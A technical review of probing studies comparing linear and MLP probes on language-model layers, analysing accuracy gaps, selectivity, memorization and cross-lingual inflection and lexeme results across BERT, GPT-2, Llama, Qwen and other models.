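Both probes do worse on the second layer, and the gap widens because the simpler probe loses more. On dependencies, the bilinear probe drops by 5.2 points and the MLP by 3.0. The MLP therefore shares more than half of the bilinear probe's loss, and only the remaining 2.2 points could reflect information changing from a form the bilinear probe can use to one it cannot. The share of the bilinear probe's errors that the MLP removes grows much less than the gap in points, because the bilinear probe makes more errors on the second layer.

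If memorized words caused the wider gap, the MLP's advantage at memorizing should grow as well. The accuracies on random labels, worked out from the selectivities, give little sign of that:

| Task | Layer | Random labels, linear or bilinear | Random labels, MLP-1 | MLP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | First | 71.2 | 92.8 | 21.6 |
| Part of speech | Second | 65.2 | 88.2 | 23.0 |
| Dependency heads | First | 83.0 | 93.5 | 10.5 |
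| Dependency heads | Second | 78.3 | 88.1 | 9.8 |

On dependencies, the MLP's lead on real heads almost doubles between layers, while its lead on random labels shrinks slightly. This makes memorization a less likely reason for the change but does not rule it out, because random labels measure only how well a probe can memorize.

### The most accurate layer may not be the best representation

A linear probe tags words 0.6 points less accurately on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity rises from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher because it is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use what it has learned about that word's usual tag.

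A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose 90% of words each have only one possible tag and the other 10% are ambiguous. One layer encodes the identity of every word but only enough context to resolve half of the ambiguous cases. A probe on this layer can learn the tags of the unambiguous words from its training labels, so it scores 90 + 5 = 95%. A later layer no longer encodes which words they are, but it encodes the correct tag for 94% of them, so a probe there scores 94%. The earlier layer's score is one point higher, even though only the later layer encodes the correct tag for most of the ambiguous words.

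The higher selectivity on the second layer fits this account but does not prove it. Selectivity rises there because the linear probe gets fewer random tags right, which would also happen if the layer had lost information about words. A comparison with an untrained encoder offers some support for the account, since the linear probe reaches nearly the same tagging accuracy on the untrained encoder as on the second layer but learns random tags much more easily on the untrained encoder. Hewitt and Liang also write that probes on the second layer are more selective for both tasks and all probes, but in their own figures the bilinear probe's selectivity falls from 6.7 to 6.2.

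Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues that gives the probe a static word vector as well, addresses the problem more directly. It measures

information added = H(tag | static vector) − H(tag | static vector and layer)

where H is the lowest average loss that the chosen kind of probe can reach with those inputs. A deep layer no longer loses points for failing to identify the word, because the static vector already does so.

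In the invented case, adding the static vector to the earlier layer leaves accuracy at 95%. Adding it to the later layer lets an ideal probe get all the unambiguous words right. If the later layer is as reliable on ambiguous words as on the others, the total is 90 + 9.4 = 99.4%, and the ranking of the two layers reverses. In their own experiments, Hewitt and colleagues found that properties such as part of speech are accessible at deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested. They used only linear probes, so their result is about which layers contain the information, and they did not measure the gap between linear and multilayer perceptron probes at those layers.

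### A comparison across 25 models

Li and Subramani measured both probes layer by layer in far more models than anyone else. They covered 25 transformers with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, including the 12-layer BERT, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Twenty of these appear in the English results, and the other five are small models trained on a single language other than English.

The English data consists of 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives from a Universal Dependencies corpus, with eight inflection labels and 7,848 lexemes. For example, "walked" has the inflection label past tense and the lexeme label *walk*. At each layer, the researchers fitted a ridge regression and a 64-unit MLP to the real labels, and then to random labels for the control task. The ridge weights are (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds one vector per row, Y holds the coded labels, and the penalty λ is 0.01. They trained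 the MLP for up to 100 passes over the data, and stopped early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improved.

These are the accuracies for the 12-layer BERT. Depth runs from 0% (the input to the first layer) to 100% (the output of the last layer).

| Depth | Inflection, linear | Inflection, MLP | Gap | Lexeme, linear | Lexeme, MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 94.1 | 0.7 | 85.8 | 90.6 | 4.8 |
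| 25% | 97.1 | 97.8 | 0.7 | 77.3 | 88.8 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 97.7 | 98.3 | 0.6 | 66.5 | 80.8 | 14.3 |
| 75% | 96.6 | 97.5 | 0.9 | 56.4 | 71.9 | 15.5 |
| 100% | 95.1 | 96.0 | 0.9 | 50.7 | 62.9 | 12.2 |

The gap on inflection stays below one point in every layer, but it equals 11% of the linear probe's errors at the bottom, 26% in the middle layers and 18% at the top.

On lexemes, the gap in points between the MLP and linear probes triples by three-quarters of the way up BERT. The share of the linear probe's errors that the MLP removes peaks at 51% a quarter of the way up, then declines steadily to 25%. Whether the MLP's advantage grows or shrinks through the upper half of BERT therefore depends on the measure.

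From the bottom layer to the top, lexeme accuracy falls by 35.1 points with the linear probe and 27.7 with the MLP, so most of the decline affects both probes. Increasing non-linearity can account for only the 7.4-point difference. The later version of Li and Subramani's paper, whose abstract states that lexical identity weakens with depth, therefore describes the decline better than an early version, which concludes that lexical information becomes "progressively non-linear". Their probes of intermediate training checkpoints suggest that training produces part of this weakening. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, lexeme accuracy falls both with depth and with further training, while inflection accuracy stays high.

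The bottom of the network can be an exception when a model splits words into fragments. On Russian, both probes identify only about 31% of lexemes from Qwen2.5-7B's input vectors, but 96% a quarter of the way up. The probes use only the last fragment's vector, which at the input contains nothing about the earlier fragments, so neither probe can recover the stem. The gap at the input is near zero because this information is missing, not because a linear probe can easily identify the lexeme.

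### The MLP's gains on inflection

Li and Subramani also report accuracy for each form, averaged over all layers. For the 12-layer BERT, the MLP's gain differs greatly between common and rare forms:

| Form | Test words | Linear | MLP | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 3,587 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 0.3 |
| Base form of a verb | 1,833 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 0.4 |
| Plain adjective | 1,785 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 1.3 |
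| Plural noun | 1,247 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 0.6 |
| Past tense | 1,003 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 0.5 |
| Third person singular | 249 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| Comparative adjective | 76 | 81.7 | 91.0 | 9.3 |
| Superlative adjective | 52 | 75.9 | 93.9 | 18.0 |

Multiplying each gap by the number of words gives about 74 extra correct answers out of 9,832, or 0.75 points. Just over half of these are for adjectives, which make up a fifth of the words. Adjectives were also the largest source of the MLP's advantage in the error analysis of ELMo taggers.

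The fitting method probably explains part of the gap on comparatives and superlatives. Ridge regression penalizes squared error on zeros and ones, and a rare label contributes little to that error. The probe can therefore fit well on average while scoring a superlative below the much more common plain form. A linear probe with a softmax might recover some of the 18 points without a hidden layer.

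### Accuracy gaps and selectivity gaps

Li and Subramani call the difference between the two probes the linear separability gap, but they define it differently in different versions of their paper. An early version subtracts the linear probe's accuracy from the MLP's. The later one subtracts selectivities, so that

selectivity gap = accuracy gap − control gap

where the control gap is the MLP's lead on random labels. At the bottom of BERT, the inflection gap is 0.7 points by the first definition and 0.7 − 21.6 = −20.9 by the second. These are the components at all five depths:

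| Depth | Inflection: accuracy gap | Control gap | Selectivity gap | Lexeme: accuracy gap | Control gap | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 | 21.6 | −20.9 | 4.8 | 11.7 | −6.9 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 18.6 | −17.9 | 11.5 | 19.0 | −7.5 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 14.6 | −14.0 | 14.3 | 20.8 | −6.5 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 10.0 | −9.1 | 15.5 | 18.5 | −3.0 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 8.2 | −7.3 | 12.2 | 15.5 | −3.3 |

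The selectivity gap on inflection moves 13.6 points closer to zero between the bottom layer and the top. Nearly all of this change comes from the control task. As words become harder to recognize, the MLP loses more of its ability to learn random labels than the linear probe does. The accuracy gap changes by only 0.2 points, so the change in selectivity doesn't show that inflection becomes more nonlinear with depth.

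On lexemes, the control gap rises and falls much as the accuracy gap does. The random labels are unrelated to dictionary forms, so this suggests that the MLP's lead on lexemes mostly reflects better word recognition. Ridge regression recovers word identity less well than the MLP, especially in BERT's middle and upper layers.

The sign of the lexeme gap also differs between the versions. The early one reports negative gaps of 20 to 50 points for every model family in every language, with the largest in the early layers. In the later version's tables, the MLP leads on lexemes at all five depths of BERT and of a small French model, where its lead reaches 20 points. Negative gaps of 20 to 50 points remain mainly in Turkish and in some models' last layers. Because the results change this much between versions of the same study, the lexeme gap evidently depends on the experimental setup as well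 as on the language models.

### When the MLP does worse

The two gaps change in an unusually orderly way across the layers of the 12-layer BERT. Medians over all the English models show how the gaps change more generally. The MLP results for inflection are missing for mT5.

| Depth | Inflection: median gap | Models where the MLP leads | Lexeme: median gap | Models where the MLP leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
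| 0% | 0.4 | 15 of 19 | −0.3 | 6 of 20 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 10 of 19 | 5.4 | 13 of 20 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 11 of 19 | 7.7 | 18 of 20 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 12 of 19 | 4.3 | 18 of 20 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 9 of 19 | −9.4 | 7 of 20 |

The inflection gap shows no clear trend with depth, while the lexeme gap rises to the middle of the network and then turns sharply negative. In Llama-3-8B, the MLP leads by 2.4 points three-quarters of the way up but trails by 18.1 in the last layer, where it scores 56.8% against the linear probe's 74.9%. Six of the 20 models are further-trained copies of others in the list, so they are not independent cases.

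In principle, an MLP with enough hidden units can do at least as well as a linear probe, but 64 units are too few to guarantee that here. The MLP first reduces each vector to 64 numbers, g(W₁h), and computes every lexeme's score from those. The matrix of scores for all words and lexemes therefore has rank at most 64, or 65 with the constants. With a linear probe on Llama-3-8B, the rank can be up to 4,096, the number of entries in the vector.

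An MLP probe with two hidden units per vector entry can reproduce any linear probe. That is 1,536 hidden units for the 12-layer BERT and 8,192 for Llama-3-8B.

A low-rank probe can still do the task. Two numbers can distinguish thousands of lexemes if each lexeme has its own direction in the plane. But the directions then lie close together, and small variations in a word's vector make the probe choose the wrong lexeme. At the bottom of Pythia-6.9B, where each fragment has the same vector in every sentence, the MLP identifies 97.6% of lexemes with its 64 units. Higher up, a word's vector varies with context, and a narrow probe is less able to handle the variation.

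The MLP is also limited to 64 units three-quarters of the way up Llama-3-8B, where it outperforms the linear probe, so this limit cannot fully explain the last layer's result. The last layer's vectors may be poorly suited to a narrow probe, or the optimizer may have stopped at a poor solution. Training MLPs of several widths on that layer would help distinguish these explanations.

In some cases the training clearly failed. On the last layer of GPT-2-Small, the MLP identifies 7.5% of lexemes and the linear probe 53.0%. The MLP's selectivity implies that it also got only 1.4% of the random labels right, compared with 40.9% for the linear probe, so it learned almost nothing on either task. The MLP on a layer a quarter of the network's depth earlier identified 70.5% of lexemes.

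At the bottom of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP scores 66.6% on inflection and the linear probe scores 91.3%. The MLP's width does not explain this gap, because 16 hidden units would be enough to reproduce a linear probe for the task's eight labels.

Selectivity can disguise such failures, because a badly trained probe also does badly on random labels:

| Model and depth | Inflection accuracy, linear | Inflection accuracy, MLP | Selectivity, linear | Selectivity, MLP |
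|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0% | 91.3 | 66.6 | 19.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-2-Small, 100% | 90.9 | 83.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 |

The selectivity gap is positive in both rows, which by Li and Subramani's definition means that the MLP extracts more selective signal. But the MLP is 25 points less accurate in one row and 7 points in the other, so a layer-by-layer plot of selectivity gaps should also show the accuracies.

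### When the linear probe is handicapped

Ridge regression has a weakness of its own when there are many labels. Suppose three equally common lexemes lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line. Fitting zeros and ones by least squares, with a negligible penalty, gives these scores at position x:

- left lexeme: 1/3 − x/2
- middle lexeme: 1/3
- right lexeme: 1/3 + x/2

The middle lexeme never has the highest score outright, since it ties with the others at x = 0 and one of the outer lexemes scores higher everywhere else. Statisticians call this masking. A linear probe trained with a softmax avoids this because it can use the scores −2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1, which pick the right lexeme at all three positions.

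With more dimensions, lexemes are less likely to lie between one another, but 7,848 lexemes are still crowded in 768 dimensions. Some of the MLP's 14-point lead at BERT's middle layer may therefore disappear if the linear probe uses a softmax. Results from three sizes of GPT-2 are consistent with this, since the lexeme gap at the middle layer is 14.6 points with 768 dimensions, 11.4 with 1,280 and 10.7 with 1,600. Larger models differ in other ways too, so the pattern is only suggestive.

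The choice of layer can affect accuracy more than the choice of probe. On GPT-2-Small, the linear probe's inflection accuracy falls from 97.1% halfway through the model to 90.9% at the top. Li, Cotterell and Sachan found a 4.5-point part-of-speech gap on the same model, but only the MLP could use layers below the last. Since changing only the layer lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on a similar task, the layers quite plausibly account for most of that gap.

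### The order of tasks by depth

Many studies summarize a task's progress through the layers in a single number. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) present two such measures for BERT, both obtained with edge probing. The center of gravity comes from a probe that reads a weighted average of all the layers. If s(ℓ) is the weight the probe learns for layer ℓ, then

center of gravity = Σ ℓ s(ℓ) / Σ s(ℓ)

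The expected layer comes from a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

By measures of this kind, BERT's layers seemed to follow the order of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, then dependencies, entities, semantic roles and coreference.

Both measures depend on the probe as well as on the language model. Suppose a linear probe and an MLP get the following scores on the same vectors:

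| Layers available | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 |
| 0 to 1 | 70 | 88 |
| 0 to 2 | 80 | 90 |
| 0 to 3 | 90 | 90 |

Each added layer improves the linear probe by 10 points, so its expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 10) / 30 = 2.0. The MLP improves by 8, 2 and 0 points, so its expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2. The MLP can compute from early layers what the linear probe can read only after the model has computed it. If the size of this effect differs between tasks, changing the probe could also change the order of the tasks by expected layer. Edge probing uses an MLP throughout, so its published order is for MLP probes.

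Li and Subramani adopted these measures in *Echoes of BERT*, an October 2025 version of their paper that covers eight tasks, including part of speech, dependencies, entities and semantic roles. The measures can locate a task in the network, but they summarize all the layers in one number, so they cannot show at which layers a linear probe falls behind an MLP.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) conclude that "pseudo-cognitive appeals to layer depth" may not be the best explanation of how BERT works. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes into account the word's position in the sentence, the probe's stage of training and the random seed. With it, they found stronger regularities than those tied to layers.

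Their criticism also applies to small changes in the gap. If position and random seed affect a probe's results more than depth does, the rise from 0.1 to 0.4 points on part of speech between ELMo's layers could easily be noise. The rise from 2.8 to 5.0 points on dependencies is less likely to be noise, but confirming it would also take repeated runs and a breakdown by the distance between a word and its head.

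## How the gaps differ between model families and languages

At the same relative depth, the gap on inflection is close to zero in nearly every model, while the gap on lexemes ranges from −4 to +29 points in English alone. Most of that range comes from the linear probe, which is much more accurate on lexemes in some models than in others. One result on Qwen2.5-1.5B and one on Turkish seem to favor the MLP, mostly because the MLPs did badly on random labels.

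Few studies allow such comparisons. *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* reviews over 270 probing studies, which together cover more than 200 tasks and 150 language models. Only three of those models had been tested on more than 20% of the tasks, and part of speech was the only task tested on more than 20% of the models. Holmes itself uses linear probes, so it doesn't measure how much better or worse multilayer perceptron probes do. For tasks on pairs of words, almost the only evidence across families is Ray Choudhury and Kalra's finding of nearly equal gaps on semantic roles for BERT and RoBERTa, which share an architecture. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the 25 models that Li and Subramani probed, and only for inflection and lexemes.

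### English models at mid-depth

The table shows lexeme accuracy halfway through each of the 11 base models (those not further trained to follow instructions) whose vector width Li and Subramani list. The last column is the MLP's lead on random labels, calculated from the selectivities.

| Model | Entries per vector | Linear | MLP | Gap | Gap on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 61.0 | 90.1 | 29.1 | 31.2 |
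| GPT-2-Small | 768 | 67.1 | 81.7 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 768 | 66.5 | 80.8 | 14.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1,280 | 71.1 | 82.5 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 1,024 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 10.8 | 17.0 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 1,024 | 73.7 | 84.3 | 10.6 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 75.5 | 83.3 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
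| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 69.4 | 73.2 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 86.5 | 82.3 | −4.2 | −0.4 |

The MLP scores between 78% and 86% on nine of the 11 models. The linear probe's scores range from 61% to 86.5%, and the gap is usually small where the linear probe does well. The MLP makes 75% fewer errors than the linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B but 31% more on Pythia-6.9B.

Across these models, the gap on lexemes and the gap on random labels correlate at 0.98, or 0.93 without the two extremes, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. So the differences between families, like the changes between BERT's layers, mainly reflect how much better the MLP recognizes words than ridge regression does, not how each family encodes the relation between *walk* and "walked".

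Comparing models at the same relative depth can be misleading, because the halfway layer might be a good layer for one model and a poor one for another. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) compares BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA and reports that related models can hold linguistic information at different depths. The study is about where the information is, not the gap between two kinds of probe, but the same problem applies to any table like the one above. Still, the order of the families is fairly stable. At both one-quarter and three-quarters depth, the order from largest to smallest gap among these models is Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12-layer BERT, GPT-2-Small, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. At the halfway point, only BERT and GPT-2-Small trade places, and their gaps differ by 0.3 points.

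On inflection, the mid-depth gap differs little between English models. It lies between −1.0 and 1.1 points in 18 of the 19 models with results for both probes, and is −1.6 in the other. All three sizes of GPT-2 have slightly negative gaps (−0.6 to −1.0), while BERT and DeBERTa have slightly positive ones (0.3 to 0.6). Reading direction probably doesn't explain this difference. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and BERT and DeBERTa process it in both directions, but Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B also process text from left to right and have positive gaps.

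### Vector width and memorization by the linear probe

A linear probe can memorize more words when the vectors are wider. At the input to the first layer, each word fragment has one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. Take d word types whose vectors have d entries and are linearly independent, and stack the vectors as the rows of a square matrix X. For any labels Y, the weights W = X⁻¹Y then give

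XW = Y

so the probe reproduces all d labels exactly, even if they are random. With 768 entries that is 768 word types, and with 4,096 entries it is 4,096. The English data contains 11,720 word forms, so neither probe can store them all this way. But frequent words count for more in the squared error and make up most of the text, so a few thousand go a long way.

These are the inflection results at the input, where random labels and selectivity both refer to the control task for inflection:

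| Model | Entries per vector | Random labels, linear | Random labels, MLP | Selectivity, linear | Selectivity, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 768 | 58.6 | 80.2 | 34.8 | 13.9 |
| GPT-2-Small | 768 | 59.2 | 73.3 | 34.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 1,024 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 1,024 | 66.0 | 87.3 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1,280 | 60.3 | 77.3 | 32.4 | 15.7 |
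| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 71.4 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 64.0 | 81.1 | 28.9 | 11.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 80.5 | 93.8 | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 76.9 | 78.5 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 92.5 | 96.5 | 1.7 | −2.5 |

The linear probe's selectivity falls from about 35 points in the narrowest models to between 2 and 13 in the widest, which changes the meaning of the selectivity gap. The gap is −20.9 points on the 12-layer BERT and +0.9 on Llama-3-8B, even though the MLP learns random labels better on Llama-3-8B than on BERT. The gap closes because the linear probe has caught up with the MLP at learning random labels. The linear probe's selectivity on Llama-3-8B is only 4.1 points, which leaves little room for the MLP's to be lower.

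Width varies together with the tokenizer (the program that splits text into words and fragments), the training data and other factors, so the table alone does not prove that width is the cause. Comparisons within a family are better because they keep the tokenizer fixed. The linear probe's accuracy on random labels rises by 4.8 points from GPT-2-Small to GPT-2-XL, as the width doubles, and by 6.0 points from the smaller BERT to the larger. It reaches 85.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584, compared with 71.4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. All three comparisons agree with the derivation, although the effect within GPT-2 is modest.

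Vector width does not explain the result for OLMo-2-7B well. Its vectors are as wide as Llama-3-8B's, but the linear probe's accuracy on random labels is ten points lower. It is even lower than on Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors are little more than half as wide. Fragmentation is not an obvious reason, since the OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3-8B tokenizers both split about 36% of the English words and Pythia's splits 39%. The spread of the vectors is not an obvious reason either, since it takes 404 directions to account for half the variance of OLMo-2-7B's first-layer vectors, 373 for Llama's and 391 for Pythia's. Something else about the vectors must make words harder to tell apart, but the results do not show what it is.

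Width matters much less in higher layers. Halfway through the network, the linear probe gets 42.1% of the random inflection labels right on both the 12-layer BERT and OLMo-2-7B, which is more than five times as wide. It gets 49.2% right on Llama-3-8B and 55.8% on Pythia-6.9B. A word no longer has one fixed vector at that depth, so the argument about d independent vectors does not apply there.

### Qwen2.5-1.5B and very large activations

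In English, the MLP is more selective than the linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B's inflection at all five depths, by 4.7 to 10.5 points, but it is never more accurate. Halfway through the model's layers, the MLP reaches 95.6% accuracy and the linear probe 95.9%. The MLP's higher selectivity there comes entirely from the control task, where it gets 30.9% of the random labels right and the linear probe gets 37.0%. The same kind of MLP gets 56.7% of the random labels right on the 12-layer BERT.

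One possible explanation is the size of the numbers in the vectors. Li and Subramani report entries of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B reach only 30 to 40 in the last layers. In Qwen's middle layer, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance.

Such values should disturb the MLP more than the linear probe. Multiplying one entry by 8,000 makes almost no difference to ridge regression with a small penalty, because the solution divides the weight on that entry by 8,000. Rounding errors can still cause trouble, since the formula squares the entries. The MLP's optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001, at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. One such step changes a hidden unit's input by 0.001 if the entry is 1, and by 8 if the entry is 8,000, so the large entry can outweigh the unit's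 other inputs. Rescaling the vectors before training would avoid this, but the description of the probe training includes no such step.

The results do not support this explanation very well. The MLP does worst at the input, where it trails the linear probe by 25 points on inflection, but no single direction dominates there, since it takes 184 directions to explain half the variance. In the middle layer, where one direction dominates, the MLP is the best lexeme classifier in the English comparison. GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B also have a single dominant direction in their middle layers, and on those models the MLP is less selective than the linear probe on inflection, as usual.

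Li and Subramani also ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on five other languages, where its activations are presumably large too. At mid-depth, the selectivity gap on inflection is −14.9 points in Chinese, −17.4 in French, −12.0 in German, −10.4 in Russian and −1.4 in Turkish, against +5.8 in English. At the input, the MLP comes within 0.6 points of the linear probe's accuracy in all five. The problem therefore seems specific to the English runs. The instruction-tuned copy of the model shows the same failure at the input, which rules out a single bad run, but a difference in how the English probes for this model size were trained could explain it. The 29-point lexeme gap in English is also suspect, because Qwen2.5-1.5B's gap is at most 15 points in the other languages.

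### Base and instruction-tuned models

Six of the English models also come in an instruction-tuned version. At mid-depth, the gaps are:

| Model | Lexeme, base | Lexeme, tuned | Inflection, base | Inflection, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −4.2 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.1 | 29.0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
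| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Tuning changes the lexeme gap by less than three points, which is small compared with the differences between families. The gap grows in Gemma and Pythia, shrinks in Qwen2.5-7B and stays the same in the other three.

The pairs also happen to show how noisy the MLP results are. At the input, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B give identical linear results on both tasks, to the last digit reported, so their input vectors must be practically the same. The MLP still scores 91.9% on inflection with one version and 93.0% with the other, and its accuracy on the random labels is 86.8% and 92.9% respectively. If refitting an MLP on nearly the same vectors can shift real accuracy by 1.1 points, then inflection gaps of that size are weak evidence about a model family, and a selectivity gap of five or six points may also be noise.

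### Six languages

Four base models appear in most of the languages: Qwen2.5 in both sizes, the multilingual mT5, and Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. Their mid-depth gaps on inflection are below. The English MLP result for mT5 is missing.

| Language | Goldfish | mT5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| English | 0.4 | – | −0.3 | −0.3 |
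| French | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| German | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turkish | −0.9 | −5.6 | −2.4 | 1.3 |

In French, German and Russian, the MLP leads in 11 of 12 cases and ties in the other. Each lead is within the noise, but their consistency suggests a small real advantage. At least in German, much of this advantage comes from rare forms. Averaged over the layers of the German Goldfish model, the MLP gets 81.7% of superlatives and 89.6% of comparatives right, compared with 54.2% and 70.8% for the linear probe. These forms make up 2.4% of the test words but account for half of the MLP's extra correct answers. The MLP's advantage in English was also concentrated in rare forms, and least squares handles rare labels poorly in any language.

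The Chinese inflection task is effectively a coarse part-of-speech test. Chinese words barely inflect, and apart from three plurals among more than 6,000 test words, the labels only separate nouns, verbs and adjectives. The Chinese gaps of about half a point are in line with those on English tagging.

On lexemes, languages differ far more:

| Language | Goldfish | mT5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
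|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −9.0 | −20.5 | 0.3 | −4.9 |
| English | 11.6 | 1.3 | 29.1 | 6.2 |
| French | 20.2 | 2.4 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| German | 8.7 | −9.3 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Russian | 5.6 | −19.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Turkish | −50.9 | −62.2 | −49.9 | −23.9 |

Lexeme selectivity is hard to compare across languages because it depends on how many forms a lexeme has. If a probe learns that "walked" belongs to *walk*, this can help it with "walks", whose vector is probably similar. A random label for "walked" is no help with "walks", which has its own. In a language with one form per lexeme, that advantage disappears and the real task becomes as arbitrary as the control task. The linear probe's selectivity at mid-depth follows this closely:

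| Language | Forms per lexeme | Goldfish | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| German | 1.32 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| English | 1.49 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| French | 1.77 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 15.7 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 7.4 | 0.3 |

Selectivity in Chinese is zero because of the vocabulary, so a selectivity gap near zero there is not evidence about either probe. Turkish should rank highest, but it does not.

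### The Turkish exception

Li and Subramani single out Turkish, where the selectivity gap is positive for several model families, especially on lexemes. They infer that an MLP can extract selective signal in Turkish that a linear probe misses. The gap is mostly negative in Chinese, French, German and Russian.

The accuracies are evidence against that interpretation for lexemes. Halfway through the layers of the Turkish Goldfish model, the linear probe identifies 96.8% of lexemes and the MLP 45.9%. The MLP has higher selectivity, 14.2 points against 7.4, only because it trails the linear probe by even more on the random labels, with 31.7% against 89.4%. Turkish has by far the smallest dataset, with 20,881 words, while Russian has 193,320. The MLP is trained in small steps and stopped early, so it may not have had enough examples, whereas the linear probe uses ridge regression, which computes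 its solution directly.

The linear probe's 89.4% on random labels is oddly high. The Turkish data has 11,680 word forms, which occur 1.8 times each on average. A random sample of test words would therefore include many forms that never occur in training, and no probe could have learned their random labels. The lexeme test probably covers mostly frequent words, since its counts by part of speech add up to only 391, compared with 3,057 for English. Testing mostly frequent words could also explain why Turkish breaks the pattern for forms per lexeme.

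On Turkish inflection, the MLP tends to be more selective than the linear probe where it is less accurate. At mid-depth, the MLP is 5.6 points less accurate and 8.2 points more selective with mT5, but 1.3 points more accurate and 5.0 points less selective with Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest evidence for a real Turkish exception comes from Qwen2.5-7B at three-quarters depth, where the MLP is 2.1 points more accurate, making 17% fewer errors, and 1.1 points more selective. At the same depth, the instruction-tuned version has the same accuracy gap, but the MLP is slightly less selective than the linear probe.

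The Turkish result lacks independent support. The shared MLP in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* also had its largest lead in Turkish, but a linear probe trained on Turkish alone closed the gap. Turkish words carry long chains of endings, and a model that splits the words into fragments might well encode the combination of endings in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Testing this would require more Turkish data than Li and Subramani had, and an MLP that at least matches the linear probe on lexemes.

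## Whether a gap shows that information is stored nonlinearly

When an MLP probe beats a linear one, the gap doesn't by itself show that the language model stores part of the information nonlinearly. The MLP can also do better because it memorizes words, because the simpler probe lacks an interaction between two words, or because one of the probes fitted the data badly. White and colleagues inferred nonlinear storage from such a gap for BERT's syntax, and Li and Subramani did the same for lexemes in an early version of their paper. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues make the more basic objection that a gap is no evidence of how much information the vectors contain.

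### The information argument

The argument rests on the same breakdown of a probe's loss that Zhu and Rudzicz use, H(T) − I(T; R) + KL. The KL term, which is the probe's own error, cannot be negative. The mutual information I(T; R) between the label and the vector therefore has a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

For English part-of-speech tagging, H(T), the uncertainty about the tag before one sees the vector, is 3.61 bits. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on multilingual BERT has a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. If a linear probe on the same vectors had a loss of 0.30 bits, it would give a lower bound of only 3.31 bits, but the vectors would still contain the same amount of information. The difference of 0.07 bits would come entirely from how closely each probe approximates the true probabilities.

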